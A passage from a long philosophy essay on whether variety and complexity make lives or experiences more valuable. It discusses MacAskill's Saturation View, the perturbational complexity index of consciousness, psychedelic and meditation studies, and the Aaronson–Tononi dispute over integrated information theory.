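On the Saturation View, adding a copy of someone to the world does less good, even if she enjoys her life just as much, but the difference is tiny until there are vast numbers of people like her. MacAskill thinks two blissful clones are a lot better than one. The view also implies that the value of creating someone could depend on aliens we will never meet. MacAskill finds this less strange than it sounds. If trillions of exact replicas of ancient Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be natural to take that into account before making another.

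In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one, so a copy adds experience. If they shared one, we could copy a brain in agony without causing any more pain, and torturing someone would be less wrong if a brain in the same state existed elsewhere. Your own brain might also stop producing experience tonight because it had entered a series of states that another brain had already been in.

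He also argues from how we use scientific evidence. In a large enough universe, a few astronomers will get a misleading reading of the temperature of space. We can normally assume we aren't among them, because accurate readings are far more common. But if identical experiences were a single experience, each possible experience of a reading would occur exactly once, and misleading ones would be no rarer than accurate ones.

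Vidal and Delahaye hold that a second copy adds almost no depth. If Bostrom is right, their rule leaves out a whole extra stream of experience. Counting exact duplicates only once, as his opponents do, wouldn't satisfy people who dislike monotony either, because a life that differed only in the colour of one background object would still count in full. As MacAskill notes, the best future might then consist of an enormous number of nearly identical lives.

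An infinite universe is also a problem for the Saturation View. Bostrom points out that in such a universe, every possible state of a human brain almost certainly exists somewhere already. On the simplest version of MacAskill's theory, every human region of the landscape would then be full, and nothing we did to human lives could make the world better or worse. MacAskill leans towards using infinitesimal numbers to break the ties, so that an extra happy life still adds some value.

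### Varied hells and unequal worlds

In Diverse Hell, Satan tortures each of an enormous number of people in a different way. In Uniform Hell, the same number of people are all copies of whoever suffers most in Diverse Hell. If variety among good lives makes a world better, variety among terrible lives might seem to make a world worse. MacAskill weakly feels that Diverse Hell is worse, even though everyone in Uniform Hell suffers at least as much as anyone in Diverse Hell. Many people simply want less suffering, which would count against Uniform Hell.

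Treating good and bad experiences alike has a worse consequence, which MacAskill calls the cheap suffering problem. With the function used above, four units of one kind of agony have a value of −0.98, and a fifth lowers it by only about 0.01. A faint pleasure of a new kind, with a welfare of 0.05, has a value of nearly 0.05. Creating both the extra agony and the pleasure would therefore be better than creating neither. A function that saturates more slowly delays this result but doesn't prevent it. MacAskill considers this problem the strongest argument against his view. A commenter on the follow-up worried that it could make the suffering of farm animals count for less, if their experiences are more alike than ours.

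He suggests that we could treat all suffering as one type, so its variety wouldn't matter. This would remove the preference for Uniform Hell, but the badness of that single type would still have a limit. Adding up suffering without limit would avoid that, but a minuscule risk of enough suffering could then outweigh a near-certain utopia. Livermore counts variety only among good experiences and treats suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare. Some philosophers find it arbitrary to treat good and bad so differently. Livermore answers that good and bad are very different, and that we have no more reason to assume symmetry between them than asymmetry.

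Valuing variety can also favour inequality. Suppose a billion people all lead fairly good lives of the same kind, with some resources to spare. A reader called Vitalik objected that, on this view, it would be better to turn one of them into a tycoon than to share the resources, because there are no tycoons yet. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's life differs in kind, and not just in money or welfare. On his view, inequality never makes things better if variety stays the same.

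Livermore considers a medicine that can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. The value of variety is a reason to save the small group, but this seems to give its members' lives extra weight. He allows that equal respect may matter more than variety in this case. He thinks variety is a stronger reason when we are deciding whom to bring into existence, for example when fertility treatment is scarce.

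### Different minds and complex minds

Suppose a world contains a million kinds of creature, each of which feels a single thing, such as warmth, the taste of salt or a low hum. That world has variety but lacks complexity. If every mind were instead a copy of the same brilliant composer, the minds would be complex but there would be no variety among them. People who recoil from hedonium could be reacting to the lack of either, because they usually imagine it as both simple and repetitive.

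It also matters whether we compare lives or experiences. Livermore illustrates this with two worlds, each containing three people who have three experiences in turn.

| | Abe | Betty | Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Y | X, Z, Z |
| Right World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |

Each experience occurs three times in each world, so the worlds are equally varied if we compare experiences. If we compare lives, Left World is varied and Right World isn't, although the lives in Right World contain more variety on average. Livermore prefers to compare lives, partly because it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins. MacAskill leans towards comparing experiences, because comparing lives might require us to help people with unusual lives before people who are worse off but more typical.

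Another commenter on the newsletter described a life that includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship, art and moral effort, and asked how bad it would be to copy it for ever. That seems less bad than repeating one burst of pleasure. If experiences are what count, the Saturation View can agree, because the copied life would cover many parts of the landscape. The view would still leave out the artist who lives like a monk and paints only one kind of picture.

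In MacAskill's theory, complexity is one of the features that distinguish types of experience. It affects where an experience lies in the landscape, not how much value it adds there. Suppose complex and simple experiences are two distant types, again with f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), and the complex type already has three units of welfare while the simple type has none. One more unit of welfare would add about 0.03 in value if the experience were complex and about 0.63 if it were simple. Even a simple experience with a tenth of a unit would add about 0.10.

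A varied world would probably still contain many complex minds, because there are more ways to be complex than to be simple. Ten features that can each be present or absent allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow over a million. If each combination were a separate type of experience with equal room for value, most of the possible value would lie in complex experiences. We would then have a reason to create complex minds without valuing their complexity for its own sake.

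Defenders of complexity could instead set a higher maximum for complex experiences. This is mathematically possible, but they would have to justify it separately, because the value of variety doesn't require it. Aquinas thought that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not necessarily better than one angel and one stone. Similarly, on the Saturation View, adding a simple, happy mind to a universe that already has many complex ones could improve it more than adding another complex mind with the same welfare.

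## Brains that are awake, anaesthetised or almost empty of content

Simple, happy minds can exist only if something simple can have a mind. If the constitutive claim is true, a creature that felt only warmth might still need an intricate brain, or might be impossible. Most of the evidence comes from humans, because researchers can record the same person's brain when they are awake and when they feel nothing.

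In a 1998 article in *Science*, the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman linked consciousness to brain activity that is both integrated and highly differentiated. In *Consciousness Integrated and Differentiated*, Tononi starts from experience itself. When you watch a friend speak, you see her face and hear her voice in a single experience, so it is integrated. It is also differentiated, because it is one of countless conscious states you could be in. If she sneezed or the lights went out, you would be in a different one a fraction of a second later. If the brain activity behind consciousness has these two properties, it should be complex when people are conscious and much less complex when they aren't. Tononi later developed the idea into integrated information theory.

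This prediction differs from the idea that conscious brains are simply more active. During some epileptic seizures, large parts of the brain are active in the same way at the same time, but the person is unconscious.

### Measuring the response to a pulse

In *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013), Casali, Tononi and colleagues turned the proposal into a measurement called the perturbational complexity index. They wanted a test that didn't require people to see, hear, move or follow instructions, since some patients with brain injuries can do none of these but may still be conscious.

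The researchers hold a magnetic coil against the head and send a pulse through the skull to stimulate a small patch of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse a hundred or more times and average the recordings. Random activity differs from one pulse to the next, so averaging removes most of it and leaves the response to the pulse.

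From the averaged recording, researchers estimate where in the cortex the currents came from and which were too strong to be background activity. They put the results in a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment, entering 1 if that place was responding at that moment and 0 otherwise.

They then use a method called Lempel-Ziv complexity to measure how far a computer can compress the grid. One common version reads through a string and cuts off a piece whenever it reaches a sequence it hasn't cut before. It cuts ten zeros into four pieces: 0, 00, 000 and 0000. It cuts 0100011011 into six: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. A string that produces more pieces is harder to compress, and the difference in the number of pieces grows with longer strings.

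The last step adjusts for how much of the grid is active, because a grid with few 1s has less room for different patterns. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives the formula as

PCI = LZ / C, where C = L × H(p) / log₂ L

LZ is the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the grid, L is its number of entries, p is the proportion of 1s, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). C is roughly the complexity of a random grid with the same proportion of 1s. For a grid of a million entries, a tenth of them 1s, C is about 23,500. If the brain's response had a complexity of 12,000, the index would be about 0.51.

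A response scores highly only if it reaches many regions and they react in different ways. The score is low if the response stays near the coil. It is also low if the response spreads everywhere but every region does the same thing, because a few patterns then describe the whole grid.

When one volunteer was awake, the brain's response to a pulse scored 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response that scored 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a large wave across much of the cortex, but the response still scored only 0.23.

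### Sleep, anaesthesia and injury

Casali and colleagues analysed 208 recording sessions from 32 healthy people and 20 patients with severe brain injuries.

| Condition | People | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Unconscious under midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Unconscious under xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Unconscious under propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
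| Drowsy on a lower dose of propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovering from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Those in a minimally conscious state show some signs, such as following an object with their eyes. People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and these two could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down. Their high scores show that the index doesn't simply measure how much someone can do.

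Dreaming is a useful test for the same reason. One sleeper scored 0.46 during REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, and reported a dream on waking. That score is within the range for people who are awake, but it comes from only one person.

The three anaesthetics work in different ways, and sleep differs from all of them, so a drug's side effects are unlikely to explain all the low scores. But Casali and colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating and wanted a larger, independent group of patients.

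Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, began with 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could say afterwards whether they had been conscious. A single cut-off on their complexity index separated every conscious condition from every unconscious one. Researchers generally take values below the usual cut-off of 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness (*Segregated brain state during hypnosis*). A perfect result is less surprising when researchers choose the cut-off to fit the same people, so the patients who couldn't report anything were a harder test.

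Of the 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, 36 (94.7 percent) scored above the cut-off, as did 9 of the 43 patients in a vegetative state. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports similar results from another 24 patients. The index was high in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive patients.

The unresponsive patients with high scores might be conscious but unable to show it. If they aren't, a brain can respond in a complex way without being conscious, so complexity isn't sufficient for consciousness. But the constitutive claim is only that complexity is necessary. The three minimally conscious patients with low scores are a bigger problem for that claim. If they were conscious during the test and their scores were accurate, consciousness needs less of this kind of complexity than the cut-off suggests. However, their awareness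 may have come and gone, and the index can be wrong if the pulse hits damaged cortex.

### More varied signals under psychedelics

Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*, looked for brain activity more varied than that of ordinary waking life. They reanalysed recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, made without a pulse, from people resting after a placebo and after a psychedelic drug. They turned each two-second stretch of signal into 1s and 0s, depending on whether the signal was above or below its average strength, and measured its Lempel-Ziv complexity.

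After correcting for changes in the balance of slow and fast brain waves, brain signals were more varied in 12 of 14 people on psilocybin, 14 of 15 on LSD and all 19 on ketamine. The average increase was statistically significant for LSD and ketamine but not for psilocybin. The two people whose signals didn't become more varied on psilocybin also reported the weakest experiences.

Signal diversity also tended to rise with the overall intensity of the experience on psilocybin and ketamine. But the researchers compared several measures with more than a dozen ratings for each drug, and in such small groups a few strong correlations could easily arise by chance. They also warned against casually describing the psychedelic state as a "higher" level of consciousness.

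Later studies have mostly found the same increase. In *The entropic brain today*, Carhart-Harris (2026) counts at least ten, on DMT, LSD, ketamine and psilocybin. In one, the increase under DMT correlated with ratings of how rich the experience was. He is reviewing his own hypothesis that more unpredictable brain activity goes with a greater "felt breadth" of experience.

Brain scans that track blood flow have given less consistent results. *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy* notes that one earlier study found more complex spatial patterns under LSD but not under psilocybin. Another study's data don't support a significant effect of either drug on the measure that study introduced. Carhart-Harris replies that many such measures aren't suited to detecting the effect, because these scans show fine spatial detail but miss rapid changes. He may be right,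 but the hypothesis becomes harder to test if researchers decide which measures count after seeing the results.

The brain's response to a magnetic pulse shows no such increase. *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* reports that a low dose of ketamine made resting signals more varied but didn't significantly change the perturbational complexity index. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* reports the same pattern for psilocybin. This may be because some brain regions become more independent of one another. Their signals would then vary more over time, but a pulse to one region wouldn't produce a more complex response in the others.

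Lempel-Ziv complexity, like Kolmogorov complexity, is highest for random strings, so the extra variety under psychedelics may not be integrated differentiation. Carhart-Harris accepts that his hypothesis is mainly about entropy, which can be high without any structure.

Caffeine raises similar doubts. It increases brain complexity during sleep, according to *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep*, but few people would expect coffee before bed to make their experience during sleep richer. Still, increased alertness doesn't fully explain the effect of psychedelics. Carhart-Harris cites a study in which LSD increased signal diversity but the stimulant methamphetamine didn't significantly increase it.

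### Awareness with almost nothing in it

Some meditators report being wide awake with no thoughts and no sense of time or self. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger treats these reports of "pure awareness" as evidence about the simplest kind of consciousness. In *Minimal phenomenal experience* (2020), he develops the concept from earlier research and sixteen case studies, and suggests that only the brain's model of its own alertness remains in such a state. A person lying awake in a silent room can be alert without attending to anything in particular, and pure awareness might be the experience of that alertness alone.

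Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, surveyed meditators online in five languages about experiences of pure awareness. They received 3,627 responses and could use 1,403. Half of these 1,403 respondents had meditated for at least ten years. Each participant chose one such experience and answered 92 questions about it on a slider from 0 to 100.

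The researchers then looked for groups of questions whose answers tended to vary together, and settled on twelve. Four groups concern what may be missing from the experience: time, effort and desire; thoughts and feelings; perception of the body and space; and control over one's own mind. Six concern what may remain: peace and silence, wakeful presence, luminosity, emptiness, insight, and a sense of merely witnessing. The last two cover pure awareness during sleep and a feeling of touching the world and oneself.

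The simplest experience can need twelve dimensions because these are ways in which the reports differ, not parts that every experience had. Someone with no thoughts would get a low score for thoughts, just as a silent recording gets a low score for volume.

The survey can't establish that anyone had an experience without content, partly because Gamma and Metzinger deliberately allowed for pure awareness alongside thoughts and perceptions. The twelve groups account for only 44 percent of the variation in the answers. The questionnaire also asked about a "radiant" quality twice in nearly the same words, and only about half of the participants gave two answers within ten points of each other. Participants were describing a strange experience from memory, and many had probably learned from their tradition what to expect.

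### One note on a piano

If meditators' reports of emptiness are roughly accurate, is their brain activity simple too? In *Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation*, Hinterberger, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) recorded electrical brain activity in 50 people who were trying to reach "thoughtless emptiness", and found less of it than in the other kinds of meditation they tested. Tiny Blue Dot reports a similar preliminary result from a project on pure consciousness. Long-term meditators on retreat had weaker fast brain waves during pure consciousness than while their minds wandered or they watched a film.

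But weaker activity isn't necessarily less complex, just as a song played quietly has no fewer notes. *Synergistic Correlates of Self-Dissolution in Meditation*, a preprint, instead measured how unpredictable brain signals were in 46 long-term meditators. The meditators alternated between resting, letting the boundary between themselves and the world dissolve, and deliberately keeping it in place. Overall, their brain signals were less predictable in both kinds of meditation than at rest, so losing the boundary didn't make their brains simpler in general.

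Carhart-Harris also reports increased entropy in experienced meditators during deep states, and thinks some conflicting results come from studies that mix those states with relaxation or tiredness. He counts deep meditation as an expansion of consciousness. A meditator might describe the same state as almost empty, and both descriptions could be right if an experience can feel vast and contain very little.

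None of these recordings shows whether complexity can drop very far without a loss of consciousness. A better test would be to apply the magnetic pulse to a meditator in a state of pure awareness. A score of 0.2 from someone who later described the state clearly would be strong evidence against the constitutive claim, at least as this index measures complexity. A score of 0.5 would suggest that a complex brain can have a very simple experience.

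The second result would fit Tononi's account quite well. For him, differentiation depends on how many states a person could be in, not on how much the current one contains. A meditator aware of only silence could hear a bell or remember her sister's birthday a moment later. Her brain is like a piano, which is as complicated when someone plays a single note as when they play a sonata.

A high score on the index may indicate that a person can have experiences, but not how complex their present experience is. In healthy people the index was about the same whether their eyes were open or closed, although looking round a room is a much more detailed visual experience than having one's eyes closed.

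The constitutive claim can mean that a conscious experience needs a complex brain or something like it, or that the experience itself has to be complex. Evidence from sleep, anaesthesia and injury supports the first version for human beings, while the meditators' reports count against the second. The first version gives no reason to prefer a complex experience to a simple one, since both may need the same complex system.

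### People who prize the simplest states

Some people work for years to reach these states. Woods, Windt and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Experiences of Committed Meditators Across Practices Aiming for Contentless States*, note that contentless experience is a goal of Shamatha, Thai Forest and Stillness Meditation. Respondents to Gamma and Metzinger's survey gave their highest ratings to questions about wellbeing and relaxation.

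Some meditators have experienced both the complexity of ordinary human life and a state nearly empty of content, which makes them closer to Mill's competent judges than people who have only imagined being an oyster. Many of them seem to find the nearly empty state among the best experiences they have had. If complexity were what made an experience good, they should find that state worthless, or at least much worse than an afternoon with friends.

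Meditators needn't value the simplicity of the state, though. People enjoy peace and bliss in complicated experiences too. Many meditators also hope to gain insight or, in religious traditions, liberation, so the state may be valuable partly for what it leads to. It may also appeal to them as a break from a busy life, even if they might hate to stay in it for ever.

To control for these benefits, researchers could ask meditators to compare the almost empty state with an equally pleasant pattern of intricate tingles, like the one compared with the oyster's warmth. The survey included no comparison like this, but it did include a question about whether pure awareness was the simplest kind of conscious experience people knew. The answers correlated only weakly with peace and bliss, and most of the variation in them was unrelated to any of the twelve groups.

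If complexity is one good among many, a simple experience can still be wonderful, because its peace may outweigh what it lacks. The meditators' reports are a bigger problem for the view that a mind with almost nothing in it must have a poor life. The reports also give some support to the by-product claim. If people dislike simple experiences because of boredom, the dislike should fade when desire and restlessness do, and this seems to be roughly what the meditators describe. A defender of complexity could reply that blissful people are bad judges of what they are missing, but the same is true of bored people.

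### From a marker to a requirement

Even if the index tracked consciousness perfectly in human patients, it would remain unclear whether complexity is part of consciousness or only accompanies it. Many things in the brain change together when someone falls into deep sleep, and one of them might both end consciousness and make the brain's response to a pulse simpler. The index also falls under several drugs and after injury, which strengthens the case that complexity is necessary for consciousness, but these cases all involve human brains, which normally produce consciousness in the same way.

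*Thermodynamics of consciousness* describes how researchers have adapted the index for animals, using electrical stimulation inside the brain. *Beyond mimicry* proposes a version for machines that would flip bits or change a few settings inside a system and measure how complex the effects are. But the cut-off of 0.31 comes from comparing scores with people's reports of their own experience. A worm with a much simpler response might still be conscious, and a computer might produce a very complex response without feeling anything. Without an independent way to tell whether animals or machines are conscious, there is no reason to expect a score to mean the same thing for them as it does for humans.

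A higher score is not always better. A completely random grid would score about 1, well above any healthy person. Scores among people who were awake ran from 0.44 to 0.67, but that is no reason to think the person with the highest score felt best. The diversity of resting brain signals is no better as a measure of welfare. Carhart-Harris lists panic, mania and early psychosis among the states that increase it, along with awe and creative thinking.

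## Whether conscious life requires complexity: the dispute over a conscious grid

The perturbational complexity index can't show whether a worm or a computer is conscious. Tononi intends integrated information theory to answer that question for any physical system. If the theory is true, a kind of complexity is part of what consciousness is, wherever it occurs.

### From experience to phi

In his theory, Tononi starts with features that every experience has and infers what a physical system needs in order to have them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains. Many scientists work in the opposite direction, starting with the brain and asking how it produces experience.

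Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, list the six features of experience in the theory's current version. An experience exists, and it exists for itself, not for an observer. It is specific, which rules out the other experiences the same system could have had. It is a single whole with definite limits. It also has structure. For example, someone in a music room can distinguish a piano, a blue book, several sounds and a mood, and experiences them in relation to one another.

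An experience needs only one component to meet the theory's requirement of structure. A meditator's pure awareness could therefore count as an experience if it contained, say, a bare sense of being awake.

Phi (Φ) measures integrated information, roughly the information in a system as a whole that its separate parts don't contain. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a simplified way to calculate it. He divides the system into two parts, chooses the state of one at random, and counts how many bits of uncertainty this creates in the next state of the other. He then does the same in the other direction and adds the results. Φ is the total for the division where the parts affect each other least, after adjusting for parts of unequal size.

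Two lamps that swap states every second have a Φ of 2, because setting either lamp at random makes the other's next state a coin flip, which is one bit of uncertainty in each direction. If each lamp keeps its own state instead, neither affects the other and Φ is 0. A million unconnected light sensors also have a Φ of 0, however many patterns they can form.

The full theory also determines where a conscious system begins and ends. A region of matter is conscious only if it is more integrated, as a whole, than any other region that overlaps with it. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that a heap of sand isn't conscious, that a group of people has no consciousness beyond that of its members, and that a network whose signals travel in only one direction isn't conscious either. They accept that some very simple systems may have a little consciousness. But a digital computer running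 a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing, because on this theory consciousness depends on how the physical parts affect one another, not on what they compute.

### A DVD player with more phi than a brain

In 2014, Aaronson objected that a system can have an enormous Φ while doing almost nothing. In his example, a system treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's values at a series of points. The numbers 2, 3 and 1 give 2 + 3x + x², which equals 6, 12 and 20 when x is 1, 2 and 3. Changing the last coefficient from 1 to 2 changes all three results, to 7, 16 and 29. Aaronson's version keeps only the remainders after division by a large prime, and it mixes the numbers so thoroughly that any two parts of the system affect each other as much as possible.

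At first Aaronson couldn't calculate the system's Φ, because every division tied for weakest and the definition didn't specify which to use. He broke the tie by making half the outputs duplicate the others. This reduced the mixing in the system but gave it a definite Φ, equal to half of all the information it contained. With about 100 trillion numbers, Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain. Yet DVD players use calculations of this kind to correct errors, and few people think that makes them conscious. Aaronson allowed that a large Φ might be necessary for consciousness but thought it clearly wasn't sufficient.

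One might object that a real machine couldn't connect everything to everything else. Aaronson answered that networks in which each logic gate has only a few connections can still integrate information pretty well, and that such networks can be built by connecting the gates at random. Signals also needn't flow only one way, because the system could feed its results back in as the next list of numbers.

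Tononi sent Aaronson a fourteen-page rebuttal. According to Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further, arguing that even a flat square grid of identical logic gates could be conscious if it were large enough.

A network's shape matters because its Φ depends on the network's weakest division. Cutting a square grid of a million gates down the middle breaks about a thousand connections, while cutting a line of a million gates breaks only one. The grid's Φ therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates, but the line's Φ stays tiny however long the line is.

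### The wall and the rope

To make the conscious grid easier to accept, Tononi asked Aaronson to think about staring at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it contains many places, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. Tononi argued that some physical mechanism must produce all these relations, and that a grid has the right form to do so. In the proposed match, as Barrett and colleagues explain it, each connected patch of the grid corresponds to a region of the visual field, and the patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions. Even with none of its gates switched on, the grid would have an experience of empty space.

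Aaronson pointed out that seeing a wall may feel like something without it following that being a wall does. He was more interested in why the same argument shouldn't apply to a rope. Someone looking at a rope also experiences many places in order from left to right, yet a line of gates has almost no Φ. More recent work on the theory does give lines a role, by linking the feeling of time passing to a chain of neurons connected in one direction. But this makes it harder to see why the structure of spatial experience should show that a grid is conscious, if a similar structure in a line counts for so little.

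The two men also disagreed about how to test a theory of consciousness. Tononi said that common sense once held that the Sun orbits the Earth. Aaronson replied that if a new thermometer shows boiling water to be colder than ice, we should replace the thermometer, because boiling water is part of what we mean by "hot". He thought we understand the word "conscious" only through clear cases, such as people, who are conscious, and rocks, which are not.

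A reader of his blog replied with an analogy. Someone who had only ever felt heat in an electric kettle might think it obvious that a frying pan can't get hot, since it has no plug. Each of us has felt consciousness in only one system, so our certainty that a grid isn't conscious may be just as poorly founded. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe that the grid is conscious. Pautz (2018), in *What Is IIT?*, describes the theory's attraction as a simple and elegant link between consciousness and the physical world, and other simple theories could offer that too.

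Tononi also appealed to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. It has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex, yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. Integrated information theory explains this by the small number of connections between the cerebellum's modules. Aaronson objected that Tononi treated the cerebellum's lack of consciousness as an established fact, but not the grid's. Perhaps the cerebellum has a separate consciousness that we know nothing about. Tononi can still say that the theory correctly predicts where *our* consciousness is, but that isn't enough to support a claim about grids.

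### Integrated but not intricate

Whether or not the grid is conscious, its high Φ shows that Φ doesn't measure organized complexity. "A thousand rows of a thousand identical gates, each connected to its neighbours, all off" describes a grid almost completely. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low, and so is its logical depth, because a short program could print the whole arrangement quickly. Its parts are no more varied than a crystal's, so someone who loves fugues or rainforests for their intricacy would have no such reason to admire the grid.

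Under integrated information theory, a system can also be complex with little or no consciousness. A simulated brain could hold all the intricacy of a composer's memories and still have almost no Φ if it ran on an ordinary computer. The cerebellum is, in Tononi's words, "as complicated a piece of biological machinery as any", but this doesn't make it part of our consciousness.

Barrett and colleagues think critics have misunderstood what the theory implies about an idle grid. They say its Φ could be enormous but its experience would be minimal, an empty space with no sense of time, and would never change unless the gates did. They propose replacing Φ with several measures, including average Φ, how much the contents of experience vary over time, and how complex the structure of the experience is. A large idle grid would score highly only on average Φ.

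This makes the grid less of a problem for the theory, but by giving up the idea that one number measures how much consciousness there is. In Tononi's own version, Φ is still the quantity of consciousness.

### What the Cogitate test settled

Nobody has calculated Φ for a real brain, and Barrett and colleagues say the current formula gives no value for one. It requires the probability of a system's next state given only its present state, but in the usual models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones. They therefore describe the perturbational complexity index as a proxy for Φ, not an approximation to it. The results from sleep and anaesthesia support the looser theory that consciousness in human brains accompanies integrated and differentiated activity. They don't show that consciousness is identical to integrated information, and rival theories can explain them too.

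According to one of those rivals, global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts information about it widely. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report a test by the Cogitate consortium in which supporters of both theories agreed on their predictions in advance. Researchers who favoured neither theory recorded and analysed the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

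Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that the back of the cortex would hold information about a picture for as long as the person saw it. It did hold information about the type of picture for that long, and adding recordings from the front of the brain didn't help the researchers identify what people were seeing. However, only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back picked up activity that tracked how long the picture stayed on the screen. Information about which way a face was pointing faded after about half a second, even when the face was still on the screen.

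The theory's supporters had also predicted that visual areas at the back of the brain would stay in synchrony throughout the experience, but the researchers didn't find this. They could have missed the synchrony, since only 12 electrodes covered the earliest visual areas, but they still counted the result as the most direct challenge to the theory. Workspace theory did no better. Its supporters expected a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but in the main analysis none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts.

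The consortium declined to name a winner. A later paper, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argues that the measurements are a more important problem than the theories. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice. Another collaboration, INTREPID, aims to find out whether experience changes when researchers prevent silent neurons from firing. Integrated information theory implies that it could, because under the theory a neuron that is silent but able to fire contributes to experience, as an idle gate in the grid does.

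A positive result from INTREPID would make the claim that an idle grid is conscious somewhat less absurd. The Cogitate test has little bearing on that claim, because the researchers didn't measure Φ or any proxy for it, and a theory can be right about which part of the human cortex matters for consciousness without being right about logic gates.

### Unusual brains and simple jobs

Schleisman and Levin (2026), in *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, argue that human beings vary enormously in what their minds can do, with no clear matching difference in consciousness, though people often assume that consciousness comes with intelligence. No one thinks colour-blind people are less conscious than others, for example. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later described a rich inner life in her autobiography. A woman known as EG was born without a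 left temporal lobe, which usually handles much of the brain's language processing, yet she finished graduate school and learned Russian so well that she dreamed in it.

Behaviour is no better a guide. Schleisman and Levin imagine aliens watching workers in an Amazon warehouse, who follow instructions from scanners on where to walk and what to pick up. The aliens might conclude that the workers had very simple minds. People with locked-in syndrome do even less, yet they are fully conscious.

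These examples count against the idea that more cognitive complexity always brings more consciousness. They are much weaker evidence against the constitutive claim, because all the people described have human brains with billions of connected neurons. Keller had fewer senses than most people, but we have no reason to think her brain was less integrated or had few possible states. Schleisman and Levin also acknowledge that consciousness may come in degrees, in which case people could differ in ways we don't notice.

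They suggest looking instead at the brainstem, which monitors the state of the body, and say they know of no one who has reached adulthood without one. But the brainstem also controls breathing, so we would expect this whether or not it produces consciousness.

### The argument about a moment

Tononi contrasts a person in a dark room with a photodiode, a simple light sensor. The photodiode distinguishes dark from light and nothing else. When the person sees darkness, this rules out a red room, a face, a film and countless other things she could have seen. That thought leads to a version of the constitutive argument about a single moment of experience:

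1. Every conscious experience is one of many that its subject could have had, and whatever it contains belongs to a single whole.
2. Only a system with many possible states, whose parts affect one another, can have such experiences.
3. A system like that has integrated differentiation, which is a kind of complexity.
4. So every conscious being is complex to some degree.

The word "many" is doubtful. A creature that could feel only warmth or nothing would have just two possible states. Its warmth would be far less specific than ours, but it might still be an experience. Tononi himself accepts that a photodiode has a very small amount of consciousness. If he is right, "some degree" of complexity could be very little, and the conclusion would exclude hardly anything we were tempted to call a mind.

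### The argument about a life

A more demanding version concerns a whole life, and doesn't depend on any theory of Φ:

1. Some of the best things in a life take time, such as loving a particular person, looking forward to a child's birth, or coming to understand why one keeps making the same mistake.
2. Love of this kind needs a mind that can recognise someone and remember her. Looking forward needs expectation, and self-understanding needs a view of one's own past and motives.
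3. To have all of these, a mind must be capable of many different states, and must connect them, so that yesterday's quarrel can change how today's apology feels.
4. So a life with these good things in it requires a complex mind.

This seems right, and it explains much of Haydn's advantage over the oyster, but it is a conclusion about only one kind of conscious life. Schwitzgebel's forgetful goldfish has no long memories and no understanding of itself, yet it may still enjoy every lap. A person with severe amnesia has lost a great deal, but she is still conscious and can be delighted to see her husband, even though she won't remember his visit.

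The good things in the argument are also love, hope and self-understanding, and complexity matters only because a mind needs it to have them. If a much simpler creature could somehow love its companion as deeply as we love ours, few people would think its love was worth less because the creature was simpler.

### Whitehead on contrast

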